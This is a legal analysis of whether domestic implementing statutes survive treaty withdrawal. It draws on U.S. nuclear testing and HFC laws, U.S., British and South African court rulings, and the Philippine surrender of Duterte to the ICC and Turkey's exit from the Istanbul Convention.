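According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), Congress passed a law in 1992 that barred all American underground nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the ban would be "lifted". The law went further than the treaties the United States had already joined, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons.

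India tested in May 1998, so the ban lasted less than twenty months. Pakistan and North Korea have also tested since 1996. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, but whether it does so is now a matter of presidential policy. No ratified treaty replaces the ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and it has never entered into force. In October and November 2025, President Trump suggested that the United States might resume testing. That December, the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was still unclear whether policy would change.

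The condition addresses the objection that a surviving statute can restrain one country while its rivals are free. But it is very blunt, because a test by any foreign state lifts the ban, however small that state's arsenal. The clause also does not restore the ban if other countries stop testing again. Congress could have named particular rivals, or suspended the ban for a fixed period after a foreign test.

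The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) reorganised the nuclear weapons laws but did not change the wording on testing. The section *Testing of nuclear weapons* moved from title 50 of the U.S. Code to title 10, and its starting date is still 30 September 1996. The tests of the past three decades therefore still count, and the ban remains lifted.

In *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, proposes requiring the head of the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal to certify that a test is technically necessary before it can go ahead. At present, the main obstacles to testing are practical. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, and safety and environmental rules account for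 much of that delay. According to the agency's planning document, the president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

### A statute that came before the treaty

The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases used mainly for cooling. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer phases down the same gases internationally, but Congress passed the AIM Act before the United States had joined the amendment. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, the Act passed in a spending package in December 2020 and requires an 85 per cent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, and the United States ratified it the next month, according to the Environmental Protection Agency.

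The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program concluded that ratifying the Kigali Amendment had "little practical effect" in the United States because Congress had already ordered cuts in HFCs. By the same logic, leaving the amendment should have little direct effect on those cuts. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes the AIM Act as a separate legal authority with its own reduction schedule and its own list of nearly 20 HFCs, the same ones the amendment covers. A court had struck down part of the EPA's earlier rules restricting HFCs under the Clean Air Act. The AIM Act gave the agency firmer authority and did not make it wait for the treaty.

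The AIM Act also gives some companies a reason to defend it. The EPA carries out the cuts by issuing allowances, which the U.S. Code's *American innovation and manufacturing* (2020) section defines as limited authorisations to produce or consume the gases. Companies can trade these allowances, and Levinson and Sachs expect tradable permits to turn the firms that hold them into defenders. The statute also blocked new state rules on certain uses of HFCs for at least five years, which spared companies some of the cost of meeting rules that vary by state.

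However, Congress left some of the Act's rules to the EPA's judgment. The agency decides whether to restrict an HFC in a particular use, such as home air conditioning, and can do so fully, partially or in stages. In 2026 it changed some of those restrictions. According to the EPA summary reproduced on congress.wiki, installers may still fit certain air conditioners and heat pumps made or imported before 2025. The EPA could make that change without an exit from the Kigali Amendment or a vote in Congress, but cancelling the 85 per cent cut would take a new law.

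### Four designs

The table groups these provisions by what would end them or leave them unable to operate. One act can use several designs, as the chemical weapons act does.

| Design | Examples | What ends the rule or stops it working | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freestanding | The crime of possessing chemical weapons; the ban on human testing; the AIM Act's 85 per cent cut | Repeal or amendment | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto |
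| Treaty-dependent | Routine OPCW inspections of chemical plants | The Convention no longer being in force for the United States | By modern practice, the president |
| Self-terminating | The Colombia and CAFTA-DR trade laws; probably the NAFTA law | The end of the agreement, or American withdrawal from it | The president, if he can lawfully withdraw alone; under a two-party agreement, the other government too |
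| Conditional | The ban on underground nuclear tests | A nuclear test by any foreign state | Any foreign government able to test |

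## What courts have decided

The wording of an implementing act matters only if judges apply it. After a government withdraws from a treaty, they may have to decide whether the withdrawal repealed the act, whether a statute could have prevented the withdrawal, and how far to enforce the act once the treaty no longer binds the country. Courts have ruled on the principles behind these questions, but rarely in cases about an actual withdrawal.

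### Does leaving the treaty repeal the statute?

In the United States, withdrawing from a treaty almost certainly does not repeal the law that implements it. Repealing a law takes the same steps as enacting one, a rule that comes from Supreme Court cases unrelated to treaties. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the government had agreed not to deport a student who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives cancelled that decision by its own vote, as immigration law allowed. The Court struck down this one-house veto, saying that Congress could change people's legal rights or repeal a law only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president.

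*Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) applied the rule to presidents. Congress had passed a law that let the president cancel individual spending and tax items shortly after signing them into law. The Court held, six to three, that each cancellation amounted to amending a statute, which a president cannot do alone even with Congress's advance permission. A president who argued that a withdrawal notice repealed an implementing act would be claiming more power than Clinton did, because Congress had authorised the cancellations.

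The executive branch does not claim this power. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) that a president could leave NAFTA without Congress. But it added that ending an agreement "will not necessarily suspend" the legislation that implements it, and that the effect depends on the terms of the act.

This is still mostly inference, because no American court has ruled on whether an implementing act survived a president's exit from a major treaty. As of March 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had never terminated a free trade agreement that Congress had approved under its modern trade procedures. The inference looks safe, though, because Congress's researchers and the president's lawyers agree on it despite disagreeing about much else in this field.

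*Clinton* also adds to the constitutional doubt about termination clauses. The Office of Legal Counsel defended such clauses by citing *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), in which the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the president suspend duty-free imports from countries that treated American goods unfairly. In *Clinton*, the Court distinguished that case partly because a president using the tariff law was responding to later events and carrying out Congress's policy rather than rejecting it. A clause that ends a trade law along with the agreement seems closer to the tariff law than to the line-item veto. The Office also agreed with Peck that an American withdrawal would trigger the termination clause in the NAFTA act.

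British law has the same basic rule, that ministers cannot use their treaty powers to change a statute, and adds that they cannot use those powers to deprive a statute of its effect. The UK Supreme Court explained both rules in its 2017 judgment on leaving the European Union. It cited a 1977 case about Laker Airways, which held a statutory licence to fly. The government tried to revoke the airline's designation under an aviation treaty, which would have made the licence useless, and the judges stopped it.

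No American court has applied a rule like this to a treaty exit. If one did, it might protect provisions that depend on a treaty, such as the inspections in the chemical weapons act, which would remain in force after an exit but become unusable. The protection is limited even in Britain, where the UK Supreme Court accepted that ministers may change the facts to which a law applies. The government did this when it extended the country's territorial waters, which made some offshore broadcasts illegal. A president could similarly argue that leaving the Convention only changes a fact, namely whether the Convention "is in force for the United States".

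### Can a statute stop the exit?

Courts in Britain and South Africa have stopped governments from leaving treaties without parliamentary approval, but only the British court relied on the implementing statute.

The British case, *R (Miller) v. Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union*, followed the 2016 referendum in which voters narrowly chose to leave the EU. The government planned to give notice under the EU treaty's withdrawal clause without an act of Parliament. Fairclough (2017), in *New Judgment*, reports that the Supreme Court ruled eight to three against the government.

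The UK Supreme Court majority relied on the unusual nature of the European Communities Act 1972. Most implementing acts set out the rules that a treaty requires. The 1972 Act also made later EU rules part of British law without a further act of Parliament, and gave them priority over British statutes. The court adopted the government's description of the Act as a "conduit pipe" for EU law. The majority concluded that only Parliament could authorise leaving the EU, because leaving would cut off that source of law and remove rights that people held in Britain.

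Lord Reed, in dissent, argued that Parliament had made the effect of EU law conditional on membership from the start, so leaving would not alter the Act. The majority agreed that Parliament could have done this but found no sign that it had. Parliament then authorised the notice, and the government sent it in March 2017.

*Miller* would probably not protect most treaties from withdrawal by ministers alone. The court restated the general rule that ministers can make and unmake treaties without Parliament, because a treaty does not by itself change domestic law. If the government left the Chemical Weapons Convention, the criminal ban in Britain's 1996 act would stay the same, so there would be no change to the ban for Parliament to authorise.

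Anyone drafting an implementing act therefore faces a trade-off. Provisions that don't depend on the treaty survive a withdrawal well, but for that reason they give a court little ground to stop one. An act that would collapse without the treaty has a better chance of blocking withdrawal under *Miller*, but little of it would still work if the government withdrew anyway.

The South African case began in 2015, when Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, visited South Africa while wanted by the International Criminal Court (ICC). The government let him leave. On 19 October 2016 it decided to withdraw from the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *South African High Court blocks executive withdrawal from International Criminal Court*. The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, sued. In February 2017 three High Court judges held that the government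 could not give notice of withdrawal without first getting Parliament's approval.

The government had compared a withdrawal notice to signing a treaty, which the South African constitution leaves to the executive, but the judges compared it to ratification. Bradley and Helfer explain in *Treaty Exit in the United States* that the court reasoned that signing has no direct legal consequences, while a withdrawal notice ends legal obligations. The constitution also gives Parliament the decision on whether a treaty binds the country, so the judges found it untenable for the executive to reverse that decision alone. According to TimesLIVE's *Court declares SA's withdrawal from International Criminal Court unconstitutional and invalid* (2017), they separately criticised the government's haste as "procedural irrationality" and ordered it to revoke the notice. The government did so the next month.

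South Africa's protection therefore came from its constitution's rules on approving treaties, and the court's reasoning would also apply to a treaty with no implementing act. Canadian and Philippine judges also heard challenges to treaty withdrawals but did not reverse either withdrawal.

Bradley and Helfer doubt that either the British or the South African judgment offers much guidance for the United States. No treaty has changed the American legal system as deeply as EU membership changed Britain's. The South African judges also did not answer the main American argument for presidential power, which is that legislators who approve a treaty with a withdrawal clause, without reserving a say in its use, have accepted that the executive may use it.

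### Why the American question is still open

The Supreme Court came closest to an answer in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had announced that the United States would end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as it established relations with the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and 24 other members of Congress sued, and a district judge ruled that Carter needed the consent of the Senate or of both houses.

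The appeals court reversed that ruling. It reasoned that ending a treaty need not follow the same procedure as making one. A president needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials, for example, but can generally dismiss them without it. The judges also gave great weight to the treaty's withdrawal clause, which the Senate had approved without restricting its use.

Two weeks later the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision and ordered the case dismissed. Four justices called the dispute a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Powell thought the case premature because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. Only Justice Brennan addressed whether the withdrawal was lawful. He would have upheld it, but on the narrow ground that presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise.

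In *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), 32 House members challenged President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. The district court held that the dispute was a political question and that the members lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, because they alleged an injury to Congress as an institution. The members did not appeal.

These cases left both presidents' exits in place but did not establish that the Constitution allows them. Neither case involved an implementing act that regulated private conduct, so they also provide little evidence of what such an act could do. The law on agreements that Congress approves by statute is just as unsettled. Bradley (2018) argues in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* that if presidents can withdraw from Senate-approved treaties on their own, they can withdraw from these agreements on their own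 too, but some scholars maintain that withdrawing from trade agreements requires Congress's consent.

Justice Powell's opinion suggested that a formal objection from Congress would make a difference. In 2019 Congress required the administration to give it 120 days' notice before starting to leave the Treaty on Open Skies, under which 34 countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) defended this by arguing that only the president has the power to leave a treaty, so Congress cannot even delay a withdrawal.

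In that opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel distinguished the notice period, which governed the president's dealings with other governments, from Congress's power to write domestic law. It accepted that Congress can pass domestic laws that add to a treaty or even conflict with it. Even a president who relied on the opinion's broad theory to withdraw would therefore have no basis in it for ignoring the implementing statute.

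Congress went further in the defence authorisation act it passed in 2023. Section 1250A forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), this appears to be the first statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally.

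A court would be less likely to call a breach of section 1250A a political question. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the State Department refused to follow a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports. The Supreme Court held that courts could decide whether that law was constitutional.

If a court reached the merits, it would probably follow an approach from a 1952 case, under which a president who defies a statute wins only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone. Presidents rarely win on that basis, but one did in 2015, when the passport dispute returned to the Court and the justices held that only the president can recognise foreign states. The Congressional Research Service found no precedent that settles whether the power to leave a treaty is also exclusive to the president.

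Standing could be a bigger obstacle. An early Senate version of section 1250A would have created a procedure for either house to authorise a lawsuit, but the final law left this out. Private plaintiffs might do better. Other statutes give NATO staff special visas and simplify some arms exports and government purchases involving member countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that people who lost benefits under these laws could argue that they suffered a concrete injury. By the same logic, an implementing act that gives companies valuable rights could help them challenge an exit in court, even if the act does not forbid one.

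### How narrowly judges read the chemical weapons crime

*Bond v. United States* (2014) is the main ruling on how far to apply an implementing act. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend. In revenge, she took an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and ordered another compound from Amazon. Over several months she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed them and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors nevertheless charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

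All nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, conceded that the Act's definitions seemed to cover what Bond had done. But states normally prosecute local assaults, and he wanted a clear indication in the statute before concluding that Congress had meant to take over that work. He also started from the Convention, because the Act exists to implement it. Its drafters were concerned with warfare and terrorism, and he saw no sign that they were concerned with acts like putting poison on a doorknob. His reading still allowed federal prosecution of assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering.

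There is a good argument that a court would not read the crime even more narrowly if the United States had left the Convention. Judges usually interpret a statute according to what its words meant when Congress passed it, and the Convention would still be evidence of what Congress was trying to do in 1998. Roberts used the treaty to limit the crime, so withdrawing from the treaty would not obviously limit it further.

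The opposing argument is that judges avoid reading statutes in ways that raise serious constitutional doubts, and withdrawal might create a new doubt about Congress's power to punish purely local conduct. A court could then require some link to interstate trade, foreign countries or mass harm. That requirement would make little difference to a terrorist with a tank of sarin, but it could matter for someone who made a small amount of poison at home to use against one person. State murder and assault laws would still apply in that case.

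### Whether the law needs a treaty behind it

The constitutional doubt goes back to a dispute about hunting migratory birds. Congress can legislate only on subjects that the Constitution assigns to it. In 1913 it restricted the hunting of these birds, and two federal district courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to implement the treaty. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing it.

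In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the Migratory Bird Treaty Act by seven votes to two. Justice Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass any law necessary and proper to carry it out. A treaty could therefore apparently give Congress a power it otherwise lacked, which raises the concern that Congress would lose that power when the treaty ended.

Holmes's own opinion in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a case about rent controls in Washington after the First World War, supports this worry. He explained that a law whose validity depends on an emergency can lose its force when the emergency ends. An opponent of the chemical weapons act could argue that its validity depends on the treaty in the same way. No court has decided whether that reasoning applies to an implementing act.

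If withdrawing from a treaty made an otherwise valid implementing act unconstitutional, a president could end the act by sending a notice of withdrawal, even though the Supreme Court has said that a president cannot repeal a statute alone. A court might still accept this, reasoning that the president had changed a fact on which Congress's power depended, without repealing the act. But judges would have good reason to look first for another source of congressional power to support the act.

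Justices Scalia and Thomas rejected *Holland*'s reasoning in *Bond*. Scalia argued that Congress's power to help the president *make* treaties does not let it pass whatever laws a treaty calls for. Otherwise, he reasoned, Congress could gain new powers whenever the president and Senate found a country willing to sign a treaty. On his view, a treaty never adds to Congress's power to regulate conduct at home, so withdrawing from one cannot reduce that power. The Act would need a constitutional basis other than the treaty, whether or not the United States had withdrawn.

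The best candidate is Congress's power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which the Supreme Court has read much more broadly since the 1930s. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court allowed Congress to ban marijuana grown at home for personal medical use, because home production could affect the national market. Chemicals also have a national market, as Bond's Amazon order shows. The commerce power should easily support reporting rules for chemical manufacturers, and it probably supports most of the ban on possession.

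The *Bond* justices did not address this argument because, according to the appeals court, the government had disavowed it earlier in the case. The argument is weakest for local, noncommercial conduct. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because the offence had no real connection with commerce. Congress responded by limiting the ban to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, a connection prosecutors can usually prove.

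The chemical weapons crime has no such requirement for acts inside the United States. Congress could add one with a short amendment, ideally while the country is still in the Convention, so that a prosecution after withdrawal would not have to rely on *Missouri v. Holland*.

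## What happened when states left and the law remained

The rulings on principle do not show what officials do with an implementing law after their government leaves the treaty. The Philippines, Turkey and Canada each decided to leave a treaty while a domestic law on the same subject was in force, and the results differed widely. Philippine officials used their law to send a former president to the international court from which he had withdrawn the country. Canada repealed its law before its withdrawal took effect. Hungary is a useful comparison because it belonged to a treaty but lacked a full domestic law to carry it out.

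### The Philippines: a law older than the treaty

The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, lets the court try people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, but only if national courts are unwilling or unable to do so. The Philippines signed it in December 2000. The Senate consented only in August 2011, by 17 votes to 1, and the treaty took effect for the country that November.

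By then Congress had already passed Republic Act 9851, which President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo signed in December 2009. It makes genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity punishable in Philippine courts. In *Pangilinan v. Cayetano* (2021), the Supreme Court's ruling on the later withdrawal, Justice Leonen described the Act as broader than the Rome Statute. The Act covers crimes committed anywhere if the accused is Filipino or is in the Philippines, or if the victim is Filipino.

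Most of the Act does not depend on ICC membership, so a Philippine prosecutor can charge these crimes in a Philippine court even if the country is not a member. Section 17 is less clear. It allows the authorities to drop their own case "in the interest of justice" if another court or an international tribunal is already investigating or prosecuting the crime. They "may surrender or extradite" the suspect instead, to "the appropriate international court, if any" or to another state. The clause does not name the ICC or require membership of it, but it ends with the words "pursuant to the applicable extradition laws and treaties". Lawyers disagree about whether those words apply only to extradition to another state or also to surrender to an international court.

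### Duterte's exit

Rodrigo Duterte became president in June 2016 and began an anti-drug campaign that killed more than 12,000 Filipinos, according to JURIST's *Philippines top court rejects senator's bid to challenge ICC warrant*. In February 2018 the ICC's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation. Five weeks later Duterte announced that the Philippines was leaving the court. The UN received the notice on 17 March 2018, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

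In its withdrawal notice, the Philippine government assured the other ICC members that it remained committed to punishing atrocities, "especially since the Philippines has a national legislation punishing atrocity crimes", a reference to Republic Act 9851. Its lawyers made a similar argument before the Supreme Court, saying that domestic laws already protected the rights in question and that withdrawal would only end the ICC's jurisdiction. Congress left the Act alone. Duterte's allies had majorities in both houses, so opposition in Congress doesn't explain why the Act survived. Duterte showed no wish to repeal it, and it helped him defend the withdrawal.

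Six opposition senators, a coalition of ICC supporters and the national bar association asked the Supreme Court to cancel the withdrawal. In March 2021 the Court dismissed their petitions as moot because the government had delivered its notice before they sued. It declined to follow the South African judgment that had stopped a similar exit. Leonen also wrote that there were no means of retracting a notice, which seems inconsistent with his own account of the facts, in which Gambia and South Africa had both rescinded theirs in 2017.

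After finding the case moot, the Court described situations in which a president may not withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. In one such situation, Congress has passed a law to implement the treaty after the country joined it, and the president cannot withdraw "unless the statute itself is repealed". This goes further than the British *Miller* judgment, which depended on the unusual nature of one statute, because under the Philippine rule any implementing law passed after the treaty could block an executive exit.

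The rule did not help the petitioners, because Congress had passed Republic Act 9851 nearly two years before the Senate approved the treaty. Leonen treated the Act as a decision by Congress that did not depend on whether the country ever joined the ICC. If Congress had passed the same text in 2012, it might have counted as an obstacle to withdrawal. The timing seems a weak reason for such a large difference, since a legislature that acts before a treaty is in force may be at least as committed to its substance as one that acts afterward.

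The rule may not carry much weight. Casis (2023), in *Moot But Academic*, points out that the Court didn't say whether the repeal must take effect before the president gives notice, or what should happen when a law covers more than the treaty and parts of it could stand alone. Vicente Mendoza, a retired Supreme Court justice quoted in UP College of Law's *A Webinar on Understanding the President's Treaty Powers*, called the ruling "not a decision but an advisory opinion". A later court that agreed with him could disregard the whole discussion.

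### What the Philippine law did afterwards

In 2019, the year the exit took effect, a Philippine court in Taguig convicted Junaid Awal under the Act in a case that arose from the fighting in Marawi. The court sentenced him to up to 40 years and fined him 500,000 pesos, according to a judge writing in Rappler.

*A Not So Clean Break*, by Ochoa, recounts that the ICC's prosecutor asked in June 2022 to resume a suspended investigation into the killings in the drug campaign, having concluded that the Philippines had not genuinely investigated them itself. Here, the Act is part of the explanation. It has the Justice Department, the human rights commission, the national police and other law enforcement agencies designate prosecutors and investigators, according to the text in the Supreme Court E-Library. Human Rights Watch, cited by JURIST, attributes at least 2,555 of the killings to the police.

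The Act's most important use came under Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. On 11 March 2025, Philippine authorities arrested Duterte at Manila's main airport on an ICC warrant accusing him of crimes against humanity, and flew him out that night. Three of his children asked the Supreme Court to order his release on 12 March, while the plane was still in the air. The ICC took custody of him at 12:56 a.m. on 13 March, according to *SC's Du30 ruling raises questions* (Murcia, 2026).

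The government based the handover on the domestic law. A Justice Department official cited Section 17 the next morning, and Manila Bulletin's *PH law compels turnover of Duterte to ICC* (2025) reported his view that the law left the government no choice. That overstates it, because the clause he relied on uses the word "may". The government's lawyers were more careful, arguing only that carrying out the warrant "was in line with Section 17", according to the pleading quoted in The Star's *Philippine government seeks rejection of Rodrigo Dutertes' habeas corpus petitions* (2025).

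The Philippines is not known to have surrendered anyone under Section 17 before Duterte, either during its seven years of ICC membership or in the six years after it. Officials had little occasion to do so, because the ICC had announced no earlier warrant against a Filipino. There is therefore no way to compare how readily the government surrendered suspects before and after withdrawal. The surrender of Duterte shows that the clause could still be used after withdrawal, but it does not show whether withdrawal affected its use.

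### A power without a procedure

Section 17 gives officials the power to surrender suspects but doesn't explain how to use it. The Philippines should have passed a separate law on cooperation with the ICC when it joined in 2011, according to Inquirer's *ICC warrants*, but never did. This gap was the main argument of Israelito Torreon, a lawyer for Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who had run the national police during Duterte's drug campaign. Torreon contended in Daily Tribune's *Bato's counsel* (2025) that nobody could enforce the clause until the government issued implementing rules. The American chemical weapons act had a similar gap in 1999, when companies could not file declarations until the regulations were final. Those companies had no form to fill in, but the Philippine police were able to arrest a man and put him on a plane without any rules.

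Extradition would have required a hearing before a Philippine judge. Manila Bulletin's *Extradition no can do because Duterte admin withdrew from ICC* reported that officials said extradition was unavailable, and that the justice secretary, Jesus Crispin Remulla, blamed Duterte's own withdrawal. On Remulla's account, Duterte lost the chance of that hearing because his government had left the ICC. In VERA Files' *No SC ruling says ICC warrants cannot be enforced in PH* (2026), a lawyer accredited to assist counsel at the ICC says instead that extradition takes place between two countries and the ICC is not a country. Her reason is better, because it would hold whether or not the Philippines was a member.

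Adolfo Azcuna, a former Supreme Court justice, objected that the ICC's own procedure calls for bringing a suspect before a local court first, and that skipping this could amount to an abuse of process. Whether that rule, found in Article 59 of the Rome Statute, still bound Philippine officials depends on the closing words of Section 17. *From Senator to Fugitive* (2026) argues that those words cover surrender as well as extradition, so officials may hand a suspect to the ICC only as the Rome Statute provides, which includes the local hearing.

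That reading gives suspects more protection, but it also makes the power depend partly on a treaty. If Section 17 requires an applicable treaty, and the Philippines no longer belongs to the Rome Statute, a defence lawyer can argue that withdrawal made the clause unusable. The argument fails only if the Rome Statute still applies to cases from the years of membership. On the other reading, the clause still works after withdrawal, but the suspect gets no hearing. In the weeks after the arrest, UP Law Center's *Arrest, Surrender, and Proceedings Involving Former President Duterte* (2025) listed at least four views among lawyers on whether the arrest had been legal.

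### Two votes in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court had two chances in 2026 to decide what Section 17 allows. The first involved dela Rosa. The ICC issued a warrant against him in November 2025 and made it public on 11 May 2026, and agents tried to arrest him at the Senate the same day. The Senate took him into protective custody. According to SunStar's *DOJ* (2026), the Justice Department told reporters that it still considered surrender lawful under Republic Act 9851 but was waiting for the Supreme Court.

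Dela Rosa asked the Court to bar the police from arresting him on an ICC warrant alone, without an order from a Philippine judge. His lawyers argued that the ICC had no jurisdiction after the Philippines withdrew in 2019. On 20 May the justices refused his request for a temporary order by nine votes to five, with one justice joining neither side. By then the police could not find him, as he had disappeared after a shootout in the Senate on 13 May that investigators suspected was staged to help him escape. The refusal left the police free to arrest him on the warrant, but it was not a final ruling that Section 17 is valid.

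The second chance was the case that Duterte's children had filed. In a decision dated 11 November 2026, twenty months after the arrest, the Court dismissed it by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that habeas corpus, which lets a court order a jailer to produce a prisoner, does not reach beyond Philippine territory, so the petitions became moot once the ICC held him. *4 SC justices challenge dismissal of Duterte habeas corpus petitions* (Murcia, 2026) sets out the individual opinions, which show how unsettled the clause is.

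Justice Ramon Paul Hernando questioned whether Section 17 is constitutional, because it does not specify who may surrender a suspect or provide any safeguards. Justice Antonio Kho would have struck it down to the extent that it allows surrender without involving a judge. Two other dissenters wanted the Court to review the legality of the handover but, on Murcia's account, based their dissents on that point and not on a flaw in Section 17. Justice Raul Villanueva, in the majority, thought officials had followed the applicable procedures. Leonen, who had written the 2021 ruling, agreed that the case was moot but criticised his colleagues for leaving the constitutional questions unanswered.

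Kho's best point is that if officials can arrest a suspect and fly him out before a court can act, "every subsequent case will become moot by design". The exit from the ICC had escaped review in a similar way, since the government had already delivered the notice when challengers went to court. In both cases the executive acted first and the judges found nothing left to undo. This weakens a statute meant to restrain a government, although the arrest happened to serve the treaty's purpose.

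The Court may still change its ruling. *Palace Urges Sara Duterte to File Motion Over SC Ruling* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the president's office responded to criticism from Duterte's daughter Sara, the vice president, by advising her to ask the Court to reconsider. Section 17 remains in force for now, and the Supreme Court has neither upheld it nor struck it down.

### What else could explain the surrender

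The Rome Statute alone, without the Act, might explain the handover. Under Article 127, a state that leaves must still cooperate with investigations that began before its exit took effect, and its exit does not affect any matter "already under consideration" by the ICC at that date. But only the ICC's preliminary examination had begun before the Philippines left, and the court did not authorise an investigation until 2021, two years after the exit.

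Duterte's lawyers argued that a preliminary examination was not enough to preserve the ICC's jurisdiction after the Philippines withdrew. In April 2026 a majority of the ICC's appeal judges disagreed, so the court kept jurisdiction over crimes allegedly committed between November 2011 and 16 March 2019, according to JURIST's *ICC confirms jurisdiction in Philippines ex-president Duterte case*. The majority thought it would defeat the treaty's purpose if a government could escape jurisdiction by withdrawing as soon as it learned that the prosecutor was looking into its conduct. Leonen had written in 2021 that the Philippines had to cooperate with whatever process the ICC had begun.

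So there was a reasonable argument in March 2025 that the country still had a duty to hand Duterte over. The Inquirer article argues that the government, without a cooperation law, in effect relied on international law. Remulla denied this. When Senator Imee Marcos, the president's sister, questioned him, he insisted that the government had followed domestic law and had not cooperated with the ICC, according to Manila Bulletin's *DOJ chief persons charged by ICC must face international body*. President Marcos had earlier said that his government would not cooperate with the ICC, and the Act may have let him surrender Duterte without openly contradicting that.

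Treaty duties that survive withdrawal are not enough on their own. Burundi left the ICC in 2017, and the judges held that it too must keep cooperating with an investigation authorised before its exit. Ochoa notes that killings, disappearances and torture have continued there with almost total impunity. The difference is that the party that governed Burundi when it withdrew has stayed in power.

In the Philippines, Marcos succeeded Rodrigo Duterte as president after winning the 2022 election in alliance with Duterte's daughter, Sara. Marcos later fell out with both of them, and in February 2025 the House of Representatives, which his allies controlled, voted to impeach her. Rodrigo Duterte was arrested five weeks later. Republic Act 9851 and Article 127 were the same when Marcos was refusing to cooperate, so neither can explain why he changed course. But the ICC warrant was new, as was the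 political split, and nobody can know what Marcos would have done with a warrant in 2023.

The political explanation for the timing is the most convincing, but it doesn't make the Act irrelevant. A president who wanted to surrender Duterte still needed a legal basis to give the public and the courts, and an existing statute was much easier to use than a new bill. The Act enabled a willing government to do something the treaty was meant to achieve, but it would not have forced an unwilling one to do it. The attempted arrest of dela Rosa adds little evidence, because he too was an ally of Duterte. A real test would be a warrant for someone the sitting government wanted to protect.

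The Act will also become less useful over time for surrendering people to the ICC. Section 17 applies only if another court is already dealing with the crime, and the withdrawal ended the ICC's ordinary jurisdiction over events in the Philippines after 16 March 2019. Philippine courts can still try later killings under the Act, but the ICC would usually have no case for which officials could surrender anyone.

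### Turkey and the Istanbul Convention

The Istanbul Convention is a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence. Turkey was the first country to ratify it, in March 2012, and its parliament passed Law 6284 the same month. The law lets a family judge order a violent man to leave the home and stay away from the victim. Local governors can arrange shelter and protection, and the police can issue some orders in an emergency. A man who breaches an order faces three to ten days in detention, and longer if he does it again.

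All of this can operate without the Convention. The law lists the Convention among the agreements officials should base their work on, but a judge can ban a husband from his wife's street without any international body. The Convention's monitoring, however, is done by an independent group of experts that assesses how each member protects women. The group published a report on Turkey in 2018, but it has no mandate to assess a country that has left.

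President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan withdrew Turkey from the Convention by a decision published on 20 March 2021, and the exit took effect on 1 July. Parliament had approved the treaty by law, so opposition parties, bar associations and women's groups argued before the Council of State, the highest administrative court, that only parliament could approve leaving it. A chamber of the council rejected their claims in July 2022 by three votes to two. Like Duterte's government, Erdoğan's cited the domestic law as proof that the exit would leave nobody unprotected.

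Law 6284 stayed in force, and judges and police went on issuing orders under it. The quality of enforcement is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the number of orders had risen over the preceding years but that the authorities often failed to make men obey them, with deadly results. Most of the cases behind that finding date from before the withdrawal, so weak enforcement did not begin with it. The number of orders could have risen because judges became more willing to issue them, because violence increased, or because more women came forward. The pandemic also disrupted the figures for 2020 and 2021. The most useful measure would be the share of reported breaches that led to detention in the same courts before and after July 2021.

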